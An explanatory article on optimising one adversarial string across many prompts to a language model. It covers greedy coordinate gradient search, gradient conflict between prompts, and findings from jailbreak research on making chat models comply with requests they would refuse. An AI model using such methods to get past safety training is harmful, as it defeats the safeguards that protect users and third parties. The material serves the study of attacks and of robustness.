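# Optimising one adversarial string against many different prompts: gradient conflict and how it is handled

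## What does it mean to optimise one string against many prompts?

An adversarial string is text added to a prompt, often at the end, to change how a language model replies. Most such strings look like gibberish because a computer search picks them for their effect, regardless of their meaning. The simplest kind only has to work on one prompt. A universal string is one fixed piece of text meant to have the same effect on many prompts, including prompts not used in the search.

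*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for looking for such strings. They are a more serious threat than one-off attacks, since anyone can copy a finished string and use it without access to the model. They also help diagnose models, because an effect that holds across different prompts points to something general about the model. Safety researchers have mostly studied strings that make chat models answer requests they should refuse. The mechanics are the same for a harmless goal, so suppose we want a string that makes a chat model begin every reply with "Bonjour", whatever the user asked.

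### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Common English words are usually one token each. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can handle. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "that" with 0.08. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

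A loss is a single number, computed from the model's probabilities, that measures how far the model is from producing some wanted text. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of that text. If the wanted next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it, so its loss is the sum of their losses. After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the loss on "all the" is about 0.82 + 0.26 = 1.08.

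Jurafsky and Martin describe training as adjusting the model's weights to reduce this quantity. A search for an adversarial string keeps the weights fixed and changes the text instead.

The target text in such a search is normally the opening words of a reply. In the "Bonjour" case the opening is the whole goal, but for most real goals it stands in for the full reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Scoring a complete reply would mean generating it token by token and computing gradients back through every step, and there is seldom a single correct reply. They scored only the opening, and found that once a model had begun a toxic reply, the rest was also toxic without further pushing.

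### A gradient for a choice of token

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a function, measuring how the output would change if that input moved a little. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest (Tsvetkov, 2022, lecture slides), so lowering the loss means stepping the opposite way.

Tokens are discrete, so it is not obvious how to calculate a slope for them. A way round this goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers by swapping single characters, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains it clearly. The token at a given position is written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the chosen token is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding matrix, the table of numbers the model computes with for each token, gives exactly the row for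 the chosen token. Unlike a row lookup, this multiplication can be differentiated, which gives a slope for every entry in the list, including those that are currently 0.

Those slopes give an estimate of how any token swap would change the loss. Replacing token *a* with token *b* takes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is *g*(*b*) − *g*(*a*), where *g* is the slope. Every candidate for the position shares the *g*(*a*) term, so *g*(*b*) alone is enough to rank them. A single backward pass computes all the slopes together and therefore scores every token in the vocabulary at every position in the string.

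### One objective for the whole batch

The set of prompts that the search works on is the batch. If the prompts are x₁ to xₙ, the string is s, and ℓᵢ is the loss on prompt i with its own target text, the search tries to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(x_i \oplus s)$$

The symbol ⊕ means "followed by". The prompts stay fixed, and only s can change, with the same s used in every term. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average without changing which string is best. Wallace and colleagues wrote their objective as an average, the expected loss over a whole population of inputs, and estimated it on batches.

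The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient for the whole batch is the sum of each prompt's gradient with respect to the shared string. This total does not show how far the separate gradients agreed.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The best-known way of minimising this sum for a chat model is greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). In outline, each round uses the summed gradient to shortlist promising swaps, each of which replaces one token at one position. The search then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures the true loss summed over the prompts, and keeps the swap with the lowest total. The next round starts from the new string.

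Invented numbers show both stages. Suppose the batch holds two prompts, and four words are candidates for one position in the string.

| Candidate | Estimated change, prompt 1 | Estimated change, prompt 2 | Sum of estimates | True change in summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 | not run |
| seven | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| plainly | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| under | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | not run |

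The shortlist has room for two words, so the search tests "seven" and "plainly". "Seven" had the better estimate, but putting it in the string raises the loss, so the search chooses "plainly". "River" looked like the best word for the first prompt, but it missed the shortlist because of the second prompt.

Zou and colleagues described their method as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position first and compares swaps only there. Their method compares swaps at all positions. When the task was to make the chat model Vicuna-7B produce one exact piece of text, this change raised the success rate from 25% of targets to 88%.

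### Why text needs the second stage and images do not

An image classifier takes in a grid of nearly continuous brightness values, so an attacker can move every pixel a tiny amount in the direction given by the gradient and still have an image. The gradient is reliable for such small moves. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that the linear estimate behind all these methods is most accurate near the current point, and that a token swap can land far from it. The swap can't be made smaller. Token-level methods therefore treat the gradient as guidance only, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) puts it, and check it against the real loss.

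Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient ranks token swaps, using the harmless task of finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For 50 features, they generated swaps from the gradient's shortlist and checked where the gradient had ranked the ones that helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranking, though the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked ones helped more often. So the gradient seems poor at picking the best swap but useful as a coarse filter, which is about what a two-stage search needs. However, the experiment had only one objective at a time, and a batch adds together the errors in several estimates.

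*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compares image and text attacks directly. The researchers minimised the same loss on MiniGPT-4, which accepts both images and text, once by altering an image and once by searching for text of equivalent length. The text search did worse despite using about 12 times the computation, even when the image attack could change each pixel only slightly. The researchers cautioned that they had no theoretical guarantee of this gap and that better text searches might narrow it.

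Carlini and colleagues found that existing text attacks succeeded on Vicuna at most 8% of the time. They also built test cases in which a successful string was certain to exist. Brute force could find one, but the attacks still failed. The fault was in their search, so the low success rate was not evidence that the model was robust. Greedy coordinate gradient search, a better method that Carlini and Nasr helped develop, followed later the same year.

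### From one image perturbation to one string

The idea of a single change that works on many inputs began with images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph would make a classifier mislabel it. The procedure went through images one by one. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, it added the smallest change to the pattern that would alter that image's label, then shrank the pattern back to the permitted size.

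Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced this with an average loss over the images and plain gradient steps on the shared pattern, and produced their patterns 13 times faster. Their attack increased the loss, which has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image could in principle dominate the average. They capped each image's loss to prevent this. A search towards a target text decreases the loss, which cannot go below zero, so no single prompt can dominate the average in this way.

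In 2019, Wallace and colleagues adapted universal perturbations to discrete text input and called the results "triggers". They averaged the gradient over a batch, used it to propose tokens as *HotFlip* does, and re-scored the proposals by their actual loss on the batch. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word could cut accuracy on one class of examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. The 2023 search applied much the same loop to chat models trained to refuse.

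*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes greedy coordinate gradient search as a standard benchmark for language model safety. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) surveys later work, which changes the target text, the starting string, the position of the added tokens and the way of generating candidates, but mostly keeps the same core method.

### Success rate and held-out prompts

The loss guides the search, but the goal is a high success rate, the share of prompts on which the string has the intended effect. The loss can fall a lot while the success rate barely changes. If a string raises the probability of "Bonjour" on some prompt from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss on that prompt falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but the model will still almost never output "Bonjour".

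A success rate is also hard to interpret unless we know which prompts it was measured on. A string may exploit quirks of the batch it was optimised on, so researchers also test the finished string on held-out prompts, which were not in that batch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did the equivalent with photographs. The pattern they computed for the classifier CaffeNet fooled it on 93.1% of the images in the optimisation set and 93.3% of images outside it. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, fooled another network on more than 30% of new images. Zou and colleagues report separate figures for the requests in their batch and for held-out requests.

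### Three things called an ensemble

Papers in this area use the word "ensemble" for different things, and the figures are not comparable. It can refer to multiple models, as when Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two models to get a trigger that would work on a third. It can also refer to multiple strings. Zou and colleagues report an "ensemble" success rate that counts a request as a success if at least one of several strings works on it. This rate does not measure how universal any one string is. Against GPT-4 it was 46.9%, while the best single string reached 34.5%.

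It can also refer to many prompts, with one string optimised against a batch of prompts to one model. This is the sense that matters for gradient conflict between prompts. Gradients over token choices can be added only if their entries refer to the same vocabulary. Prompts to one model always meet this condition, so the arithmetic is simpler than with several models, whose vocabularies may differ.

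### Rewordings and different requests

Batches also differ in what their prompts have in common. Some contain paraphrases of a single request, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", "Which city is Peru's capital?" and "Name the capital of Peru", and one target text can serve for all of them. Others contain different requests that share only some core property. For the "Bonjour" string, the batch might contain a geography question, a request for a birthday message and a sum. In safety research, the shared property is usually that a well-behaved model should refuse the requests. Zou and colleagues used a batch of this second type, with 25 separate harmful requests, each paired with a target text that restated the request.

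There are cases in between. Wallace and colleagues made triggers for reading-comprehension models, and each trigger had to work for any paragraph and any question of a given type, such as "who" questions.

A string that works on one wording of a request is not guaranteed to work on a paraphrase. Where their strings had failed on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues had one author reword the requests, spending 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of the failures turned into successes. Some of that may be due to the new wording by itself. Either way, the outcome depended on how the request was phrased, even though its meaning stayed the same.

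## What is gradient conflict, and what does it cost?

Two prompts conflict when a change to the string lowers the loss on one and raises it on the other. Adding the prompts' gradients together hides any such conflict. Most research on this problem comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating their distances. The tasks share the network's weights as a batch of prompts shares a string, so the mathematics applies directly. The experimental results transfer less well, because training changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, while a string search swaps whole tokens.

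### Cosine similarity and the surviving fraction

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. ‖g‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. Zero is the natural threshold because a small step directly against one loss's gradient raises the other loss exactly when the dot product is negative.

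Cosine similarity compares only two gradients at a time. For a whole batch, the surviving fraction is more convenient:

$$S = \frac{\|g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n\|}{\|g_1\| + \|g_2\| + \dots + \|g_n\|}$$

The ratio equals 1 when all the gradients point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of how models learn to track states, uses a ratio of the same form to measure cancellation across examples.

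Suppose the string had only two adjustable numbers, and the gradients for two prompts were g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −6 + 1 = −5 and their lengths are 3.16 and 2.24, so the cosine is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. The sum of the gradients is (1, 2), with a length of 2.24. The separate lengths add up to 5.40, so the surviving fraction is 2.24 / 5.40 = 0.41.

The slopes predict what a step of length 1 would do in various directions:

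| Direction of the step | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against g₁ | −3.16 | +1.58 | −1.58 |
| Against g₂ | +2.24 | −2.24 | 0 |
| Against g₁ + g₂ | −2.24 | 0 | −2.24 |
| Along (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Stepping against the summed gradient lowers the total loss faster than any other direction, but here the first prompt gets all of the benefit. If each prompt had its own string, the two losses could fall by 3.16 and 2.24, or 5.40 in total. With one shared string, the total falls by only 2.24, or 41% of that. The surviving fraction is therefore the share of the available improvement that remains when all the prompts have to use the same step.

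The direction in the last row of the table lowers both losses, though it lowers the total slightly less. The prompts can therefore share a useful step even when the cosine is negative.

A low surviving fraction does not always mean conflict either. If n gradients have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, the fraction is 1/√n, which is 0.2 for the 25 requests in Zou and colleagues' batch. No pair conflicts, and the summed step lowers every loss, but each loss falls by only a fifth as much as it would with a step of the same size taken for that prompt alone.

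### When one gradient is much longer

If the first gradient is three times as long, (9, 3), and the second is unchanged, the cosine is still −0.71 because the directions are the same. The sum is now (7, 4), and a step of length 1 against it lowers the first loss by 9.30 and raises the second by 1.24. The surviving fraction rises from 0.41 to 0.69, even though the step is worse for the second prompt than before.

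With two prompts, the summed step raises the loss on the prompt with the shorter gradient when the cosine between the two gradients is below −(shorter length ÷ longer length). In the original example, the second loss did not move because the cosine was exactly at this threshold, −2.24/3.16 = −0.71.

For this reason some researchers compare each gradient with the combined one instead of with each of the others. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) say that the average gradient conflicts with a task when their dot product is negative. *PiKE* (2025), a paper on mixing training data for large models, uses the total gradient in the same way. Yu and colleagues measure the imbalance in gradient length separately, using magnitude similarity. This is twice the product of the two lengths divided by the sum of their squares, which is 1 for equal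 lengths and approaches 0 as they diverge. Tripling the length of the first gradient lowers it from 0.94 to 0.45.

The prompts' gradients can easily become unequal in length during a string search. Once a prompt produces the target text with a probability near 1, its loss is almost flat and its gradient is short. That gradient then has little influence on the sum, even if the next swap would stop the prompt from producing the target.

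Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, measured both problems, opposed directions and unequal lengths, in image networks. They found no evidence that opposed directions were peculiar to multi-task learning, since gradients from different samples of a single task could conflict even more than gradients from different tasks. Gradient lengths, however, differed more between tasks than between samples. Prompts that share one goal are more like samples of one task than like separate tasks, so this result suggests that opposed directions will be common in a batch even if every prompt has the same goal. Normalising the gradients, which means rescaling them to equal length before adding them, corrects the imbalance in length but does not change the directions. The section on averaging covers normalisation.

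### When the slopes are wrong

The numbers so far assume that each loss has a constant slope over the step. In practice the slope changes along the way, and curvature measures how fast. If a loss has slope −0.9 in some direction and curvature 2, a step of length t changes it by about −0.9t + t². A step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.08, but a step of length 1 raises it by 0.1. This could explain the numbers for "seven" in the earlier table, where the loss was estimated to fall by 0.9 but rose by 0.1. A smaller step would have avoided the rise, but a token swap can't be made smaller.

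Curvature makes the other two problems worse. In the lopsided example, the changes predicted from the slopes were −9.30 and +1.24. If both losses also had a curvature of 4 along the step, each change would be 2 higher, giving −7.30 and +3.24. Using the slopes alone would therefore overstate the gain on one prompt and understate the damage to the other. Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to opposed directions, very unequal lengths and high curvature occurring together, which they call the "tragic triad". They argue that opposed gradients alone are not harmful, since following the average gradient should still lower the average loss.

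Liu and colleagues constructed a small problem that shows how gradient conflict can stall an optimiser. Two losses form a steep valley, and one gradient is much longer than the other. Liu and colleagues minimised the average of the two losses with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. From two of the starting points, Adam jumped between the valley walls and made no progress along the floor. Elich and colleagues later reran the problem with a range of step sizes. With larger steps, Adam reached the best solution by minimising the plain sum of the losses, often faster than methods designed to handle conflict. So the stall depended heavily on step size. That is encouraging for network training, where the step size is adjustable, but much less so for optimising a string by swapping tokens.

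*GlitchMiner* searches for tokens that a model can't repeat back correctly. To keep its gradient estimates reliable, it considers only the current token's nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix. In most of the models tested, the search found fewer such tokens as the researchers widened the neighbourhood. They attribute this to worse estimates, though they didn't measure the size of the errors. *HotFlip* deals with a related problem when it plans several changes to one text. It recomputes the gradients after every change, because the old ones were calculated for the text before that change.

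### Conflict between token swaps

For text, the directions available at each round are the possible swaps. Suppose the search is considering four of them, with these predicted changes in loss:

| Swap | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| c | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| d | −2 | +1 | −1 |

Swap a is best for prompt 1 and swap c is best for prompt 2, but each raises the loss on the other prompt. Only b lowers both losses, though it ranks third for prompt 1 and second for prompt 2. A search that shortlisted only the top swap for each prompt would test a and c and never try b. Adding each swap's predictions for the two prompts before ranking puts b first, because the large gains from a and c on one prompt are offset by the harm they do on the other.

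The two columns of predictions have a cosine of −0.85 and a surviving fraction of 0.28. By both measures the conflict is worse than in the two-number example, but there is still a swap that helps both prompts.

Adding works here because the predictions are similar in size. If the predictions for prompt 1 were three times as large, the sums would be −9 for a, −4 for b, +3 for c and −5 for d. The search would then rank a first, d second and b third.

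The cosine test can show false agreement between prompts when it is applied to raw token gradients. The raw gradient has one slope for every token, but the predicted effect of a swap depends only on the difference between two slopes. Adding the same constant to every slope at a position therefore changes the cosine without changing any prediction. Suppose the current token has a slope of 10 for both prompts. The raw lists, with the current token first, are then (10, 6, 9, 12, 8) and (10, 13, 9, 7, 11), and their cosine is +0.92, even though the swaps and their effects are exactly those in the table. Subtracting the current token's slope before comparing prompts removes this false agreement.

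The search then chooses among the shortlisted swaps by their true losses, so it also matters which prompts are used to compute those losses. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for one set of added words that would help a model label film reviews as positive or negative. They shortlisted swaps on one batch of reviews and scored them on another, so a swap had to work on reviews that were not used to propose it. With the words they found, the RoBERTa language model labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

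### How much harm it does

The closest test of whether cancellation limits a shared perturbation is *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021). In adversarial reprogramming, one fixed frame of pixels around every input image makes a classifier do a different job, such as reading handwritten digits with a network trained to recognise objects. The paper's analysis of the straight-slope case reaches the same conclusion as the worked example, that the improvement one frame can achieve depends on the length of the average gradient, and therefore on how well the separate gradients agree.

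They tested this on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task, using a version of the surviving fraction that measures a gradient's length as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. After optimisation, this fraction had a correlation of 0.98 with the reprogrammed network's accuracy. The fraction was between 0.03 and 0.06 where accuracy fell below 30%. It was still only about 0.19 to 0.21 in the four cases with accuracy above 90%, so a shared perturbation can work very well even when most of the gradient cancels.

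Before optimisation, however, the measure had no significant correlation with success, and two of the failures began at 0.92 and 0.93. The researchers' explanation is that the networks initially put nearly all the images into one or a few classes, so the early gradients carried little information. The strong correlation comes from measurements taken at the end, so aligned gradients may be a result of a frame's success as well as a cause of it. The figures also can't be compared directly with those above, because they use a different measure of length. The vectors (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) score a perfect 1 on this measure, whereas their ordinary surviving fraction is 0.71.

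In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) looked for cancellation while training a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared two runs that differed only in their random seed, splitting each batch of examples into two groups and comparing the groups' gradients. One run reached 84.47% accuracy and met their definition of cancellation in 12.4% of its steps. The other reached 52.71%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and met it in 43.2%. These results suggest that cancellation goes with lower accuracy, but they come from only one pair of runs. The definition is also odd, because it counts a step if the cosine between the two gradients is negative and the average of their separate lengths is small. Two short gradients can meet that test while cancelling very little.

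However, *PiKE* reports that gradients for different tasks rarely conflict in large-scale language model training and are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tracked, throughout training, the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine, and found that it did not correlate well with performance. This fits Yu and colleagues' view that conflicting directions alone do little harm, since the share of negative cosines does not reflect gradient length or curvature. All of these experiments concern image perturbations or network weights, and none measured conflict between prompts that share a string.

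### Conflict at one point and a solution elsewhere

At some points, called Pareto stationary, no direction lowers every prompt's loss at once, judging by the gradients. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, that some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero. In the worked example, the shortest such average is (0, 1), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. It isn't zero, so the point is not Pareto stationary, and a step in the direction opposite to this average gives the last row of the first table.

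For two prompts, the condition holds only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. With more prompts, it can hold even when the gradients conflict less. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero, although each pair has a cosine of only −0.5.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives an example with one parameter, θ, and two losses, ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². At θ = ½ the slopes are ½ and −½, which cancel, although neither loss is at its minimum. Moving θ in either direction from any point between 0 and 1 makes one loss worse, so the conflict is real and we can only choose a compromise.

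It would be wrong to conclude the same about every Pareto stationary point. A point is Pareto optimal if nothing anywhere improves one loss without worsening another. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sets out the relationship: every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the reverse is guaranteed only if the losses are strictly convex, which roughly means that each is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a language model, as a function of the text it reads, has no such guarantee. Consider two prompts and a string with two words to change:

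| String | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| First word changed | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Second word changed | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Both changed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Changing one word at a time has exactly opposite effects on the two prompts, with a cosine of −1 and a surviving fraction of 0. Yet changing both words raises the probability of the target text from 0.14 to 0.61 on each prompt. A search that makes one swap at a time and accepts only improvements would never find this two-word change from the current string.

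Because tokens are discrete, there may also be no swap that lowers both losses even when the gradients allow such a step. Without swap b in the earlier table, none of the remaining swaps lowers both losses. A blend of 45% a and 55% c would lower them by 0.7 and 0.3, so the point is not Pareto stationary, but no token is equivalent to that blend.

Searches can get stuck even when they have only one objective, so no gradients conflict. Cardoso and colleagues ran the greedy search several times from the same starting text to activate a single internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. The final activations varied between runs, with a median spread of 20% of the strongest activation in their reference data. A stalled search on a batch of prompts is therefore only weak evidence that the prompts are incompatible.

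Some goals are incompatible, though. Cardoso and colleagues also tried to activate two features with one text, using an objective that rewards activating both over activating one strongly. They found that some pairs were mutually exclusive, for instance when each feature responds only to its own narrow set of words and both must be active at the same position. Other pairs combined easily. For a feature that responds to the Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, the search produced text containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

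## Why do prompts with the same core pull the string in different directions?

Each prompt's gradient is the sum of a shared component, which is the batch's average gradient, and a private component, which is the remainder. For the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) from the earlier example, the shared component is (0.5, 1) and the private components are (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0). Private components always add up to zero, so they contribute nothing to the summed step, however long they are. Here each is more than twice as long as the shared component. Prompts that share a goal can have private components this large because their target texts differ, the model resists some prompts more than others, and a token's effect depends on the text before it.

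### Target texts that restate the request

Zou and colleagues paired every request in their batch with a target text that restated it. A harmless equivalent for the "Bonjour" string would be the target "Bonjour! The capital of Peru is" for one prompt and "Bonjour! Here is a birthday message" for another. Only the first word is relevant to the goal, but the loss sums over every target token. Part of the first prompt's gradient therefore favours swaps that make "capital" and "Peru" more likely, which doesn't help with the second prompt.

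How much each target token counts depends on its current probability. It helps to convert the probability p into log-odds, m = ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no upper or lower limit. The token's loss, −ln p, falls at a rate of 1 − p as m rises, so the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla \ell = -\sum_{t} (1-p_t)\,\nabla m_t$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the target text. Suppose that late in a search "Bonjour" has a probability of 0.95 and three words of the restated request have 0.7 each. The weight on "Bonjour" is then 0.05, while the other three words have 0.9 between them. If the string affects the log-odds of all four words about equally, most of this prompt's gradient now concerns words that no other prompt needs, although the string has nearly achieved its goal.

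Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the usual loss contains two unnecessary constraints of this sort. The response pattern constraint requires an opening chosen in advance, even when the model would naturally begin a compliant reply differently. The token tail constraint requires an exact match to the end of the target, even when a small difference in the later words or formatting would do no harm. Models differ in such details. For example, Llama 3 and Gemma tended to put a blank line and bold type before a numbered step, while Llama 2 used a plain new line.

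To test whether the first constraint mattered, they optimised strings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and compared the final loss with the model's loss on its own replies to harmless requests. The loss on those replies was between 0.04 and 0.24 over the first ten tokens. The loss on the target text stayed well above that range even after the string started working, so the model complied but still gave the prescribed wording an unusually low probability.

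Loosening both constraints raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 31.5% to 85.2%. The researchers optimised each string on 20 questions and tested it on 200. The original loss's success rate also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points over three runs, compared with 0.3 for the revised method.

The pattern constraint seems to have lowered success more than the tail constraint did. Loosening only the pattern constraint gave 51.0%, though the paper elsewhere gives 71.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Loosening only the tail constraint gave 25.8%, no better than the original. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, loosening both raised success from 50.8% to 77.8%, and loosening only the pattern constraint raised it to 81.7%.

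The revised method changed more than the loss, so the two constraints may not account for all of the gain. Yang and colleagues did not measure conflict between prompts. Their explanation is that unnecessary demands shrink the set of strings that count as successful. That would apply more strongly to a batch, because a single string has to meet the specific demands of every prompt at once.

### Prompts that the model resists more

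Some prompts start much further from the target than others. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran greedy coordinate gradient search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 strings for each of four chat models. They then tested every string on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Some requests were vulnerable to many of the strings and others to only a few. Some strings failed on their own request but worked on others, which would make sense if those other requests were easier.

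The formula above shows how such differences affect the gradients. Here are three invented prompts with a target of one token:

| Prompt | Probability of the target | Loss | Weight, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Stubborn | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.0 |

The stubborn prompt has ten times the loss of the middling one but only twice the weight. The loss has no upper limit, but the weight cannot exceed 1, so a prompt's influence on the summed gradient does not grow in proportion to its loss.

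The other factor is ∇m, which measures how much a change to the string can move the log-odds. If the model is almost certain to refuse a request whichever token the search tries, ∇m may be small. Suppose the best available swap would raise the log-odds by 1 on the middling prompt and by only 0.2 on the stubborn one. Multiplying by the weights gives predicted gains of 0.5 and 0.2, so the stubborn prompt has less influence on the shortlist even though its loss is by far the highest.

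Each prompt's influence on the search also changes from round to round. As the target output's probability on the easy prompts approaches 1, their gradients shrink, and the features specific to the other prompts start to determine the search direction.

### The text before the string

Attention is the operation through which a language model passes information between tokens. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the token's representation. At each layer, attention adds a weighted mix of information from the preceding tokens to this list. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

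The same swap can help one prompt and hurt another. Suppose the last position before the reply mixes one string token with one token standing for the user's request. At full weight, the string token would contribute +1 to the log-odds of "Bonjour", an English request would contribute −2, and a French request would contribute +3, because French text already makes a French greeting likely. With equal weights, the total is −0.5 for the English request and +2 for the French one.

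If a swap raises the string token's weight from 0.5 to 0.73, the mix rises to 0.19 for the English request but falls to 1.54 for the French one. The extra weight comes from words that made "Bonjour" less likely in the English prompt and more likely in the French one. The two prompts have the same target, but their gradients for this swap have opposite signs.

Request length matters because of the same competition for attention. The model gives every token a matching score, and a token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores. If all the scores start at zero, a string token competing with one request token has a weight of 0.5, and raising its score by 1 takes the weight to 0.73. Against nine request tokens, the same change takes it from 0.10 to 0.23, a little over half the gain. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and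 a model may give little attention to a long request, so longer requests only tend to reduce the gain.

When the string follows the request, its tokens also take in information from the request, so by the later layers the same token has a different representation in every prompt. Swapping a token therefore changes a slightly different representation in each prompt.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how such strings act in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised 1,200 strings, each on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most strings worked on at least 2% of the requests and the strongest on between 20% and 60%, so a string's effect depended heavily on the request.

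The software around a chat model inserts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the string to these markers, almost every successful string stopped working. Blocking attention from the string to other parts of the text only occasionally had this effect. They also compared 300 pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same request. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful attempt into the failed one made most of the failed attempts succeed.

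So the string and the request compete for influence over a handful of positions. To measure this, the researchers computed how much of the attention output at the last marker came from each. In later layers, the optimised strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added texts, such as formatting instructions or handwritten attempts to make the model comply, and the request's own contribution shrank. Strings with a larger contribution also tended to work on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later-middle layers. This fits the mechanism, because a string that reduces the request's influence should depend less on what the request contains. The experiments did not test whether a request's length or topic changes the balance, so the effects of both in the worked examples remain predictions from how attention works.

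Ordinary instructions also depend on context. An instruction template is fixed wording that is wrapped around many different questions, which makes it a harmless relative of a universal string. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested 5 to 15 templates on each of 11 tasks, using four base models after various kinds of training. Sadrieh measured the gap in score between the best and worst template for each question, then compared the average of these gaps with the gap between the best and worst template overall. The two would be equal if the same template were always best and another always worst. On average, the overall gap was 46% of the average gap for individual questions, and on some tasks it was under 30%. The rest of the gap for individual questions came from particular combinations of template and question.

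One of the tasks asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. With the template "What's the best option?", a one-billion-parameter Llama model correctly explained a blocked view of a cinema screen but wrongly explained a parking ticket. With "Choose between", the results were reversed. Sadrieh chose these questions because the model's answers to them varied unusually widely, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

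### Do paraphrases conflict less than different requests?

Paraphrases of one request can share a target text, which removes one source of conflict. They also share a topic but differ in wording and length, and the model may be more likely to refuse some than others. We therefore expect their gradients to agree more than those of different requests, though not perfectly.

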